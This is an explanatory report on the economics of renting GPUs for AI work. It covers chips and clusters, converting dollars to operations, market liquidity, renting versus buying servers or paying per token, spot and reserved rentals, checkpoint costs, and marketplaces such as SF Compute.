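# Renting GPUs: how quickly money turns into computing power

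## What a GPU rental is and what makes a market liquid

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. Today GPUs do most of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, in both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers improve, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

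Companies that own GPUs rent them to customers, who run programs on them over the internet while the machines stay in the owner's data centre. Rentals are measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so ten GPUs for one hour and one GPU for ten hours are both ten GPU-hours. The customer pays for the full time rented, even if the GPU sits idle.

Renting GPUs has a reputation as the fastest way to turn money into computing power or, in financial terms, the most liquid. Testing that claim requires knowing what an hour of GPU time includes and what economists mean by a liquid market.

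### The chip, the node and the cluster

To produce a word or learn from an example, a computer running a neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers by one another. The entries of the result do not depend on each other, so thousands of circuits can compute them in parallel. NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, a data-centre GPU that is still the benchmark for rental prices. It has 528 "tensor cores", circuits specialised for multiplying and adding these numbers, while an ordinary server processor has a few dozen cores.

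The next limit is memory, which NVIDIA lists as 80 gigabytes for the H100. A model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter occupies 16 bits, or two bytes, so it needs at least two H100s to run at that precision. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at the same precision.

This is why GPUs come in groups. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs inside. NVIDIA's own version has eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and the wiring between them determines how fast they can do so. NVIDIA also makes a four-GPU board, on which each chip divides 900 gigabytes a second of link capacity among its three neighbours, 300 for each. Wiring eight chips together directly in the same way would leave about 130 per pair, so the eight-GPU board connects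 them through four switch chips, which let any two GPUs exchange data at the full 900.

Larger jobs need a cluster, which is many nodes connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a design for a large H100 cluster in which the nodes connect over InfiniBand, a specialised network that carries 400 gigabits a second on each link. That is 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, one-ninth of the 450 available inside a node. If GPUs in different buildings share an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending 140 gigabytes between them takes nearly two minutes, compared with about three seconds over one InfiniBand link and a third of a second inside a node. A large training run may repeat exchanges of roughly this size at each of many thousands of steps.

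How much the network between GPUs matters depends on the job. *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running language models on cheap rented GPUs, describes two ways of splitting a model. Tensor parallelism divides each layer of the model among several GPUs, which requires constant, fast communication. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so data crosses the network only between runs and a slower network is enough. Work that splits into unrelated small tasks hardly needs a network at all. So 64 scattered GPUs may be as good as a 64-GPU cluster for processing a pile of documents with a small model, but close to useless for training a large one. Tightly linked GPUs are also more fragile than scattered ones, because the whole pipeline stalls when one node drops out.

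### From dollars to operations

Researchers usually measure the size of an AI job in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. To convert dollars into operations, you need the rental price, the chip's speed and an allowance for wasted time.

NVIDIA's specification gives the H100 a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the rated speed by having the chip skip entries that engineers have set to zero in a regular pattern. Most jobs do not use sparsity. Without it, the rated speed is about 989 trillion, the figure Jeong and colleagues also use.

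No real program keeps the chip at full speed, because GPUs spend part of every second waiting for data from memory or from each other. A utilisation of 40 per cent is a reasonable working assumption for a well-run training job, and it is only an assumption. With it, one GPU-hour gives

989 × 10¹² operations a second × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The conversion from money is then

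operations ≈ (dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

Actual rents vary with the month and the terms, but at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, $1,000 buys 333 GPU-hours, or 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A million dollars buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, or 4.7 × 10²³ operations. Renting one H100 for a month of 730 hours costs $2,190 and yields about 10²¹ operations. Halving the price or doubling the utilisation gives a renter twice as many operations for the same money.

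Financial firms have started to treat this unit as a commodity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a futures contract from the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data. Its standard unit is one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour, and each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the same GPU-month as above. In October 2026 it was still awaiting regulatory approval.

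Li and colleagues themselves distrust units of this kind, because customers receive less than the rated capacity. Chips slow down when they get hot, parts fail, and some owners overstate what they have. Communication between GPUs also reduces performance, even inside a single healthy node. On a node of eight H100s, Li and colleagues measured the operation that GPUs use to pool their results and found that it scaled at 87 per cent of the ideal for small messages and 93 per cent for large ones.

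The type of work causes a bigger spread. *Agora*, a proposal by McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam to bill GPUs by consumption instead of time, reports tests of eight language models on one eight-GPU node under many settings. The jobs' use of a single resource, such as arithmetic or memory traffic, varied by a factor of up to 45. A model that generates an answer word by word can saturate the memory bandwidth and leave the tensor cores nearly idle, so 40 per cent is much too generous for that kind of inference. The conversion is most accurate for training, where it is good enough for planning.

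It also leaves out how the hours are spread over time. The 333,000 GPU-hours in the million-dollar example could be one GPU for 38 years or about 2,000 GPUs for a week. The nominal cost is the same, but the second option requires someone to have 2,000 GPUs free at once.

### Who rents out GPUs, and on what terms

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which offer GPUs alongside storage, databases and ordinary servers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, mainly rent out GPUs. Marketplaces are platforms that rent out other people's GPUs or resell capacity that others have reserved. The type of seller doesn't reliably predict the terms. McDougall and colleagues surveyed six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found that both types had flexible, fine-grained billing in their self-service offers.

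On-demand rental has a posted price, and the customer can end it at any time. Spot rental offers idle machines at a lower price, but the seller may take them back at short notice. A short reservation is a fixed block of GPU time, from hours to about three months, that the customer books and usually pays for in advance. A term contract is a negotiated rental of three months or more, often one to five years.

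*The Great GPU Shortage*, an account of the rental market in early 2026 by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that contracts make up most GPU rentals by value and that short-term rental is in many cases whatever capacity remains. Some companies, including Lambda, set aside considerable capacity for flexible customers. The part of the market that anyone can enter with a payment card is the smaller part, but people tend to get their impressions of how easy renting is from it.

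### The four parts of liquidity

Liquidity is how fast, how cheaply and in what quantity someone can exchange money for a good without moving its price. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, a standard work on the subject, calls it "a slippery and elusive concept" because it combines several properties. Kyle starts from the economist Fischer Black's description of a liquid market, in which an investor can always buy or sell a small amount immediately, with only a small gap between the buying and selling prices. The investor can also trade a large amount close to the current price by spreading the trade over a long period, or trade it all immediately at a premium or discount that grows with the amount.

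Kyle names three properties: tightness, depth and resiliency. *Measuring Liquidity in Financial Markets* (Lybek and Sarr, 2002) adds immediacy, which Black's description already implies, and breadth, which overlaps too much with depth to add much for GPUs. It also concludes that no single measure of liquidity is theoretically correct. GPU rental often does well on one property and badly on another.

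All four parts look different for GPU-hours than for shares, because nobody can store a GPU-hour. If a machine stands idle from two to three in the morning, its owner can't sell that hour later. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) puts cloud computing in the same class as electricity for this reason. An owner with idle machines is better off taking almost any price above the running cost, which helps to explain spot discounts of up to 90 per cent. Buyers can't stock up in a cheap month for use in an expensive one. The CME futures contract settles in cash, so it would compensate its holder for a rise in rents but would not supply any machines.

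Immediacy is the wait between deciding to rent and having a running machine. Getting one on-demand GPU takes minutes in a quiet market, but in a busy one the request may fail. Jeong and colleagues monitored spot capacity in one AWS region for six days in March 2026 and found H100s available less than 29 per cent of the time. Prices don't reflect these failures. *True Cost of Immediacy*, by Schurhoff, Hendershott and colleagues, examines auctions of bundled corporate loans and finds that the usual measure, the gap between buying and selling prices, badly understates the cost of trading at once because it omits failed attempts. The spot price of a GPU that is usually unavailable may likewise understate the cost of renting one immediately.

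Tightness is the gap between buying and selling prices, or in Kyle's terms the cost of turning a position around quickly. Most renters have no way to sell a GPU-hour, so the nearest equivalent is the cost of ending a rental early. An on-demand customer pays almost nothing, because the charges stop when the machine is switched off. A customer with a contract generally owes the remaining rent, less whatever a subtenant will pay. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters. Outsiders have trouble measuring even the buying price. The marketplace data in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026), a study of daily GPU price indices, are asking prices, not prices from completed deals.

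Depth is how much someone can buy before the price moves. In Kyle's model the price rises in a straight line with the size of the order:

new price = old price + λ × quantity bought,

and depth is 1/λ, the quantity that pushes the price up by one dollar. If an order for 500 GPUs raised the hourly rent by 25 cents, λ would be 0.0005 and the depth 2,000 GPUs. Kyle's dealers raise the price because a large order may come from someone with inside information. A GPU company has a plainer constraint, a fixed number of machines.

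SemiAnalysis found that on-demand providers set a price and leave it alone for long periods, while the share of machines in use goes up and down. The price therefore doesn't follow Kyle's line. It stays flat up to the last free GPU, and after that a customer can't rent more at any posted price. This market's depth is therefore better measured in free machines than in dollars. Black's impatient investor can get a whole block by paying a premium, but a GPU customer often can't. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (a later version of the same chip) in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

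Resilience, which Kyle calls resiliency, is how soon the price recovers after a shock that carries no lasting news, such as one customer taking a thousand GPUs for a week. Since on-demand prices barely move, a more practical measure is how soon free machines reappear. They come back when the customer leaves if the market is slack, but may not if it is tight, again because nobody can store GPU-hours. The only way to be sure of having a GPU next week is to keep paying for it this week, and SemiAnalysis reports that on-demand customers did this in early 2026, even after providers raised prices. Customers who fear a shortage therefore keep machines off the market and make the shortage worse. New supply is slow to relieve it because a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to Xing.

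## Deciding whether to rent chips, buy them or pay for model output

Someone who wants computing power can rent GPUs, buy servers and pay to house them, or pay a model company for each token its model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. The company runs the model on its own machines or rented ones and sends back the answer, so the buyer never deals with a GPU.

| | Renting GPUs | Buying servers | Paying per token |
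| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from payment to first use | Minutes for one on-demand GPU, if one is free | Days or weeks from stock, two to nine months for most new orders | Minutes |
| Smallest purchase | One GPU for an hour or less, a few dollars | A used card for about $60, or a current eight-GPU server for $400,000 or more | About $5 of credit |
| What the buyer can resell | Nothing on-demand; some contract customers sublet | The hardware | No unused credit, as a rule, though products built on the answers |
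| What the buyer may do | Train or run any model the buyer has, within the provider's rules | The same, within the law | Send requests to the models on offer, within the company's rules |

### Server prices and delivery times

NVIDIA publishes no price list for its data-centre chips, according to *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Prices therefore come from resellers, quotations and press reports, which give different figures. For the B200, a successor to the H100, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a list price of $600,000 per eight-GPU system, or $75,000 per GPU. The per-GPU figure is the system price divided by eight, so it includes a share of the processors, memory and network cards and is not necessarily the price of a B200 sold on its own.

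Estimates for the newer B300 are further apart. 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*, a Taiwanese news digest, cites a Financial Times report from June 2026 that put the usual US price of an eight-GPU system at about $400,000. In November, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US level, which implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000. Prices may have risen between the two reports, or the configurations may differ. Prices may also rise further, since NVIDIA has told major customers that some server systems will cost over 15 per cent more from early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA漲價15%牽動AI供應鏈* (2026).

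Old hardware is far cheaper to buy. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 V100s, a chip from 2018, entirely from second-hand parts. It cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, when a used V100 sold for about $60 in bulk. They used pipeline parallelism to run a 70-billion-parameter model at a useful speed. The old chips use so much more electricity per token that they save money overall only where power is cheap.

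Delivery times vary as much as prices:

- Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, passes on Taiwanese supply-chain figures from November 2026. New B300 orders wait 26 to 40 weeks, and most orders from the previous two quarters will arrive in the second or third quarter of 2027.
- The reseller page Viperatech's *GIGABYTE G893-ZD1-AAX5 HGX™ B200 8-GPU SERVER* gives 8 to 14 weeks for standard B200 and B300 servers and over 20 weeks for custom ones. Customers must fill in forms about the end user before they even get a quote.
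- Supermicro, a server maker, gave an estimate of 8 to 10 weeks in its Dutch shop for a B200 server. Its US shop advertised another as shipping within 24 hours of approval, but Supermicro had none in stock.
- Martin (2026), in *Lenovo Seeks To Fast-Track AI Server Deals For Partners*, reports a Lenovo programme that delivers some AI systems in under 30 days, at a time when other orders can take several months.

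Most of the gap probably depends on whether the servers have already been built. A buyer who takes a standard model from stock may wait weeks, while a buyer with particular requirements joins the queue for chips. A Dell executive said in October that projects may need 60 to 120 extra days when customers involve the company late, according to EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026).

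中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), published on a Chinese financial site on 25 June, gives a wait of 12 to 15 months for 1,000 GPUs, longer than any that suppliers reported in the autumn. It credits the figure only to an unnamed research note. The article also says that delivery had slipped to the second quarter of 2027, which was 9 to 12 months from the publication date. The two statements agree only if someone made the estimate around the end of March. The article's H100 rents also suggest that period, since they match those SemiAnalysis published for October 2025 to March 2026. The figure is therefore best read as an unverified estimate from the spring.

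The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes signs of a sudden glut by late November. One cause was a US rule of 16 November that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Deals covering thousands of B300s then needed new buyers, 鉅亨網 reports, citing CNBC. Even when the factory queue is long, a buyer with cash may do better buying unsold servers than waiting for a factory order.

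### How long a server takes to pay for itself

A server pays for itself once the rent it saves, less the cost of running it, adds up to the purchase price:

break-even in months = purchase price ÷ (monthly rent avoided − monthly running cost).

The eight GPUs in the $600,000 B200 system provide 5,840 GPU-hours if they run all month. IntuitionLabs found on-demand B200s at specialist clouds for $4.99 to $6.04 per GPU-hour in July 2026, so renting the same hours would cost $29,100 to $35,300.

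A Supermicro B200 server costs an estimated $7,400 a month to run. It has six power supplies of 5,250 watts, three of them spares, so it draws at most 15.75 kilowatts. Assuming electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 30 per cent extra for cooling, that is about $1,500 a month. IntuitionLabs puts the cost of building an AI data centre at $20 million or more per megawatt. At $20 million, this server's share is $315,000, and a landlord who recovers that over 15 years at 10 per cent interest has to charge about $3,400 a month. Repairs and staff, assumed to cost 5 per cent of the purchase price a year, add $2,500 a month.

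| Case | Monthly saving | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B200, rent of $6.04, always busy | $27,900 | 22 months |
| B200, rent of $4.99, always busy | $21,700 | 28 months |
| B200, rent of $4.99, busy half the time | $7,900 | 76 months |
| B200, three-year contract at $2.25 | $5,700 | 105 months |
| B300, rent of $7.19, server at $400,000 | $34,600 | 12 months |
| B300, rent of $7.19, server at $680,000 | $34,600 | 20 months |

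The B300 rent is the US price in late November, down from $7.72 in October (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). The two B300 rows assume the same running costs as for the B200. The first two rows of the table are close to IntuitionLabs' own figure for the H100, 18 to 24 months of continuous use. Interest at 10 per cent on the purchase price would add two to four months to those first two rows. None of the rows includes the wait for delivery, during which the buyer has to rent or go without.

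Utilisation matters more than any other input. An on-demand renter stops paying when the work stops, but an owner has already paid for the idle hours. A team that bought eight GPUs and needed them only half the time would take more than six years to recover its money, by which time the chips would be two or three generations old.

The contract row is a fair comparison with buying, because buying is also a commitment of several years. IntuitionLabs lists 36-month B200 contracts from $2.25 per GPU-hour. At that rate, eight GPUs cost $473,000 over three years, less than the server alone. A provider that paid $600,000 for the server would lose money on such a contract unless it could still earn a good deal from the machine afterwards, so few customers are likely to get this price. In mid-2026, many customers could not get a one-year contract on good terms either. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a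 gpu loan* reports that only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, sometimes with the whole contract payable in advance. That prepayment could cover the provider's entire hardware bill, in which case the renter would pay roughly as much as a buyer without owning the hardware at the end.

Resale helps the buyer. Cao and colleagues put a used H100 at $18,500 in March 2026, about half of what IntuitionLabs gives for a new one of the faster type. A B200 owner who could also sell for half the purchase price would have to recover only the other $300,000 from saved rent, which takes 11 to 14 months of constant use. But used prices are uncertain (IntuitionLabs' range for the H100 is $6,000 to $22,000) and they fall faster as chips age. Cao and colleagues fitted second-hand prices to the curve

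P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the age in months, τ sets the time scale and a β above 1 means that the decline speeds up. For the A100, the chip before the H100, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. The curve has an A100 keeping 42 per cent of its launch price after five years and about 17 per cent ten months later. It also implies 92 per cent after three years, which is hard to believe given what happened to the H100. Their data begin only three to four years after launch, so the early part of the curve is extrapolation.

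### When tokens are enough

Many people who think they need GPUs only need a model's output, such as document summaries, code or image descriptions. They can usually get it faster by buying tokens than by renting GPUs. Renting involves finding a free machine, installing software, downloading a model that may exceed 100 gigabytes and getting it to run well, while buying tokens involves entering a card number, copying an access key and sending a request.

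Paying for tokens also spares the buyer the cost of idle hardware. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by the compute-price data company Ornn, estimates that running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilisation. At 10 per cent utilisation, the cost rises tenfold, to between $1.20 and $3.50. Full utilisation is hard to reach. A GPU that rents for $3 an hour has to produce 10 million tokens an hour, or about 2,800 a second, to bring the cost down to $0.30 per million. One user reading answers at 50 tokens a second uses less than 2 per cent of that capacity. NVIDIA advertises $0.02 per million tokens for its newer chips on one open model, but this is a poor basis for a budget because it is a vendor's figure for carefully tuned software.

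A model company avoids this problem by pooling requests from thousands of customers on the same machines. Several companies also sell tokens from open-weight models. Ornn compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones, whose makers keep the parameters private, and found that the cheapest open model of similar ability completed a task for about a fifth of the closed model's cost. For a customer with light or irregular use, the cheapest option may be to pay by the token for an open model running on someone else's GPUs.

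Model companies limit how fast a new customer can spend by capping the monthly bill (a spending tier) and the requests or tokens per minute (a rate limit). In 2025 an OpenAI customer who had paid $5 could spend up to $100 a month. Customers in the top tier could spend $200,000 a month, but to qualify they needed $1,000 in past payments and at least 30 days since the first one. At that cap, a top-tier customer would have needed five months to spend a million dollars, unless they negotiated a higher limit. Anthropic's lowest tier also started at $5 and allowed 50 requests and 8,000 output tokens a minute on its mid-sized models. After $400 in deposits, the limits rose to 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens. Both companies change these limits often, so the current numbers may differ.

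Buying tokens can't replace GPUs for training, because training changes the model's parameters and a token buyer receives only text. Some companies will adjust a model to a customer's examples for a fee, but the customer must choose from the methods on offer, and the adjusted model normally stays on the company's machines. Buying tokens also doesn't work for someone who needs to run their own model or keep data on machines they control. Renting GPUs can't always replace buying tokens either, because a renter can't run a closed model at any price.

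### Where renting wins and where it loses

Renting GPUs provides computing power weeks or months sooner than buying them, but this advantage disappears when no machines are available to rent. For anyone who only needs answers from a model, paying for its output is faster than renting.

On-demand rental does best on tightness, since leaving early costs almost nothing, while the owner of a new server may lose half its price when selling it. Buying tokens is about as good, except that the customer may lose any unused credit. A fully prepaid one-year contract is worse than owning, because the customer has paid in full and has no hardware to sell.

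Buying can supply more GPUs than renting when the order is large and the buyer can wait. Dell alone had a backlog of $95 billion in AI orders at the end of its second fiscal quarter, EconoTimes reports, far more than anyone can rent with a payment card. But customers don't have those machines yet, and supply is limited even for buyers who can wait. NVIDIA has indicated that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*. Neither renting nor buying is a reliable way to get thousands of GPUs this week.

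Renting also leaves customers vulnerable in a shortage, because those who rent on demand have to keep paying to be sure of keeping their machines, whereas an owner can switch a server off for a month and still have it. Token buyers recover fastest from their own bursts of demand, because a per-minute limit frees up again within about a minute.

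## Choosing a form of rental

The terms of a rental determine who pays for idle machines and who goes without in a shortage. With on-demand rental, the seller bears the cost of idle hours, but a customer who gives up machines may find none available later. With a term contract, the customer is sure to have the machines but pays for them even when they are idle. Spot rental and short reservations fall between these two.

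### On-demand rental

To rent on demand, a customer opens an account, picks a machine type and a region, uploads a cryptographic key for logging in and launches the machine. If the provider has one free and the account's quota allows it, the machine starts within minutes. Otherwise the request fails, and the customer has to try again or look elsewhere.

Lambda's *Billing* describes a typical way of charging for rented GPUs. Lambda bills by the minute from when the machine passes its health checks until the customer terminates it, even if the customer has logged out. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU machine left running by mistake for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning costs $1,440. Lambda also charges for stored files for as long as they exist, even when no machine is using them. It gives refunds only as credits, which expire after 12 months.

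Providers don't normally take back on-demand machines, so the main risk is giving one up and failing to get another. AWS will reserve on-demand capacity for a customer to prevent this, but a reservation costs as much as leaving the machine on. AWS charges the full on-demand rate whether or not a machine is running, according to its *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*.

On-demand rental suits testing, short experiments and services whose traffic is still unpredictable. It works poorly for large training runs because a customer who rents nodes one at a time pays for the early ones while waiting for the rest, and the nodes may not share a fast network.

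### Spot rental

A spot customer requests a machine in much the same way but agrees that the seller may take it back. Some sellers set the price by auction. On Mithril, a GPU marketplace, the customer sets a maximum price per GPU-hour, and the machine starts whenever the spot price is below that limit, according to Mithril's *Compute overview*. Rising demand can therefore price the customer out.

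SF Compute, a marketplace where customers can also sell GPU time to each other, compensates a customer who loses a machine. SF Compute's *Orders* calls this arrangement a callable reservation. A customer might bid up to $20 an hour for an eight-GPU node and choose a resale multiple of 1.25. SF Compute then lists the same hours for sale at $25 each. If someone buys them, the first customer's programs stop with at most one minute's warning, and that customer receives $25 an hour, less a fee, for time that cost $20 or less. The first customer can't outbid the buyer to keep the machine. In return, callable time doesn't count towards the account's compute limit.

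Spot rental suits work that can stop and restart with little loss. traeai's *使用 EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML 和 SageMaker Training Plans 预留短期 GPU*, which appears to reproduce AWS guidance, gives as examples training jobs that save their progress regularly, batches of inference requests that can be rerun, and workshops that can manage with fewer machines than planned. A live service that uses spot rental needs other machines to fall back on.

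### What an interruption costs

A training job keeps its progress in GPU memory, including the model's current parameters and the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them. Shutting down the machine erases this memory, so a job without a saved copy has to start over.

Restarting from the beginning quickly becomes hopeless. Suppose a job needs 24 hours of uninterrupted work and interruptions come at random, every six hours on average. The chance of getting through 24 hours without one is less than 2 per cent. If W is the work needed and M the average time between interruptions, the expected time to finish is

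M × (e^(W/M) − 1) = 6 × (e⁴ − 1) ≈ 322 hours,

or more than 13 days.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the job's progress, which has to be on storage that survives the machine. After an interruption the job goes back only to the last checkpoint. But saving also takes time, so saving too often is wasteful as well. If each checkpoint takes time C to write, the job saves after every interval T, and restarting takes time R, then

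share of time lost ≈ C/T + (T/2 + R)/M.

The T/2 is there because an interruption comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when T = √(2CM).

A common training method stores about 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 980 gigabytes. Writing it at an assumed 5 gigabytes a second takes 3.3 minutes. If the job is interrupted every six hours and takes ten minutes to restart, the best interval between checkpoints is 49 minutes, and the job loses about 16 per cent of its time. The 24-hour job then takes under 30 hours. Software that writes the checkpoint while training continues can reduce the loss further.

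That job also couldn't wait for a warning before saving. One minute is enough to write only 300 of the 980 gigabytes.

The loss grows with the size of the cluster, because losing any one node stops the whole job. If a seller takes back each node once in six days on average, independently of the others, a 24-node job stops every six hours. A 96-node job stops every 90 minutes and loses about 38 per cent of its time, assuming the same time to save and restart. Spot machines would then have to be about 38 per cent cheaper than uninterrupted ones to break even. The formula also leaves out the wait for a replacement machine, which may be long in a shortage.

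Checkpoints matter for other forms of rental too, since every fixed booking ends. Lambda permanently deletes the data on a cluster's own disks when the reservation ends.

### RLBoost: using scattered spot machines

*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for reinforcement learning that runs part of a training job on spot machines and the rest on reserved ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Each round has a rollout stage, when the model writes its attempts, and a training stage, when its parameters change. The training stage needs tightly linked GPUs, but in rollout many copies of the model can work separately. When both stages shared the same GPUs, rollout took up to 73 per cent of the time.

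RLBoost runs training on reserved eight-GPU nodes and sends much of the rollout (generating answers to train on) to spot machines with two H100s each, which can be in different data centres. A new spot machine fetches the latest parameters without making the others wait. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, this means transferring 64 gigabytes, which takes about ten seconds at the full speed of the machine's 50-gigabit connection. Meanwhile, the reserved GPUs start generating some of the answers, then hand over the unfinished ones and switch to training. The system adjusts the length of this opening period each round according to how long each group of GPUs sat idle.

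In RLBoost, a central program collects each token as soon as a spot machine produces it. If the machine disappears, another one processes the question and the partial answer, then continues from there. Little work is lost, because processing existing text is much faster than generating it. This is in effect a checkpoint after every token, which is possible because an unfinished answer is only a small amount of text, while the state of a training job can approach a terabyte.

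Wu and colleagues tested models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. RLBoost processed 1.51 to 1.97 times as many tokens per hour as running everything on the reserved nodes, and 28 to 49 per cent more tokens per dollar. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain per dollar was 53 per cent when spot machines were plentiful and 37 per cent when they were scarce and often interrupted.

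The researchers simulated the interruptions by replaying a recording of real spot availability on machines that were not actually being reclaimed. They used three two-hour segments, so the results are little evidence of how a run lasting weeks would go.

The gain per dollar also depends heavily on the assumed prices, which were $10.47 per GPU-hour for reserved H100s and $2.66 for spot. The published results imply that RLBoost spent roughly $20 to $30 an hour on spot machines. If the reserved GPUs had cost $5.19 per GPU-hour, the US rate AWS posted for short H100 reservations after July 2026, the same spot spending would have increased speed just as much but raised output per dollar by only about 11 to 19 per cent.

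### Short reservations

A reservation is better for a job that can't tolerate interruptions or needs many GPUs at once. AWS calls its version Capacity Blocks. The customer enters a machine type, a number of machines, a duration and a range of dates, and AWS offers the cheapest block that fits. The customer pays the full price in advance, and AWS releases the block if the payment fails. When the block begins, the customer starts machines using the reservation number.

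AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* allows up to 64 machines per block, or 512 GPUs at eight per machine, though not for every machine type in every region. AWS places the machines in a block close together on a fast network. A customer can hold several blocks totalling up to 256 machines. Customers can't cancel, move or split a block, but they can extend one (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024). According to *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, AWS starts shutting machines down 30 minutes before the block ends, to clean them for the next customer, and sends an automatic notice ten minutes before the shutdown starts. The customer pays for the final half-hour, which is about 2 per cent of a one-day block.

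Google's Dynamic Workload Scheduler offers two quite different products, one of which, calendar mode, is a reservation. Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* gives a minimum notice of 87 hours for GPU machines. Google answers each request within about a minute and starts charging when the reservation begins. A customer can cancel if the start is more than 30 days away, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away. A customer who books at the minimum notice can't cancel after Google approves the request, because the start is less than four days away.

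The other product, flex-start, is a queue. The customer says what they need, Google starts the machines when it has them, and they run for up to seven days. Charges stop if the customer finishes early. A request for a single machine can wait up to two hours, while a request for a group can wait until the customer cancels it. Google Cloud can also deliver the whole group at once, so the customer doesn't pay for half a cluster while waiting for the other half. Flex-start suits work with a flexible deadline, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or a large batch of inference, but not a demonstration at a fixed time.

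Renting one of Lambda's 1-Click Clusters still involves dealing with people, although Lambda advertises them as "self-serve supercomputers". The customer chooses a size and a number of weeks online and submits a request, which Lambda has to approve before sending an invoice due within ten days. In October 2026, every plan on Lambda's product page had a button reading "Talk to our team". That page offers 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs, but the technical documentation gives a maximum of 512, so anyone who needs more than 512 should confirm that they are available before planning around them. Lambda doesn't extend or renew these reservations, so a customer whose job overruns has to request a new cluster.

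The minimum purchase varies widely. One H100 for one day cost about $125 as a Capacity Block at the US rate in effect from July. Lambda's smallest H100 cluster, 16 GPUs for two weeks at $6.16 per GPU-hour, costs about $33,000 before tax.

### Marketplaces and order books

On many marketplaces, the customer picks a listing, pays the marketplace and receives a login. The machines vary more than those from a single provider. In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested a marketplace that advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. They could not book the faster versions of the H100 and H200. Two other machines started in about two minutes each, but only one had the software drivers that a GPU needs. Such marketplaces suit small, independent jobs run by someone who can repair a faulty setup.

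SF Compute works more like a stock exchange. Its order book lists offers to buy and sell particular hours on particular machines. A buyer states the number of nodes, the start time, the duration and the maximum price. The order fills immediately if there is a matching offer. Otherwise, SF Compute cancels it unless the buyer has asked to keep it open. By default, orders fill completely or not at all, so a buyer who needs eight nodes doesn't end up with five.

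When two orders match, the one placed first sets the price. If a seller is already asking $15 per node-hour and a buyer arrives with a limit of $20, the buyer pays $15. If a buyer's bid of $18 is already open and a seller arrives who would accept $9, the buyer pays $18. A buyer in a hurry can therefore set a high limit without necessarily paying it, while one who can wait may get a better price by leaving a low bid open.

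SF Compute's buyers can also resell their hours, which most GPU renters can't do. A customer who reserves a node for 12 hours and finishes in eight can offer the last four for sale. At $8 per node-hour, selling all four would bring in $32 before fees. SF Compute will split an offer into pieces as small as one node for one minute, but the seller is paid only if someone buys, and only in account credit.

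In September 2026, SF Compute reported that customers on its platform had recovered, by reselling, an average of 25 per cent of what they had spent. This is the company's own figure, and an average is little help in predicting whether a particular customer could sell unwanted hours next week. If customers all finish early because demand is weak, they will be trying to sell when there are few buyers.

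The table gives the main limits of each product. GPU counts for AWS and Google assume eight per machine.

| Product | Largest size | Duration | Notice before start | Cancellation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Capacity Blocks | 64 machines (512 GPUs) per block; 256 machines (2,048 GPUs) in all | 1 to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 26 | 30 minutes to 8 weeks | None |
| Google Cloud calendar mode | 80 machines (640 GPUs) per request | 1 to 90 days | At least 87 hours; availability visible 60 days ahead | More than 30 days before the start, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least 4 days away |
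| Google Cloud flex-start | 1,000 machines per request on Google's container service, in Google Cloud's 2025 documentation | Up to 7 days | None, but the request waits for free machines | At any time |
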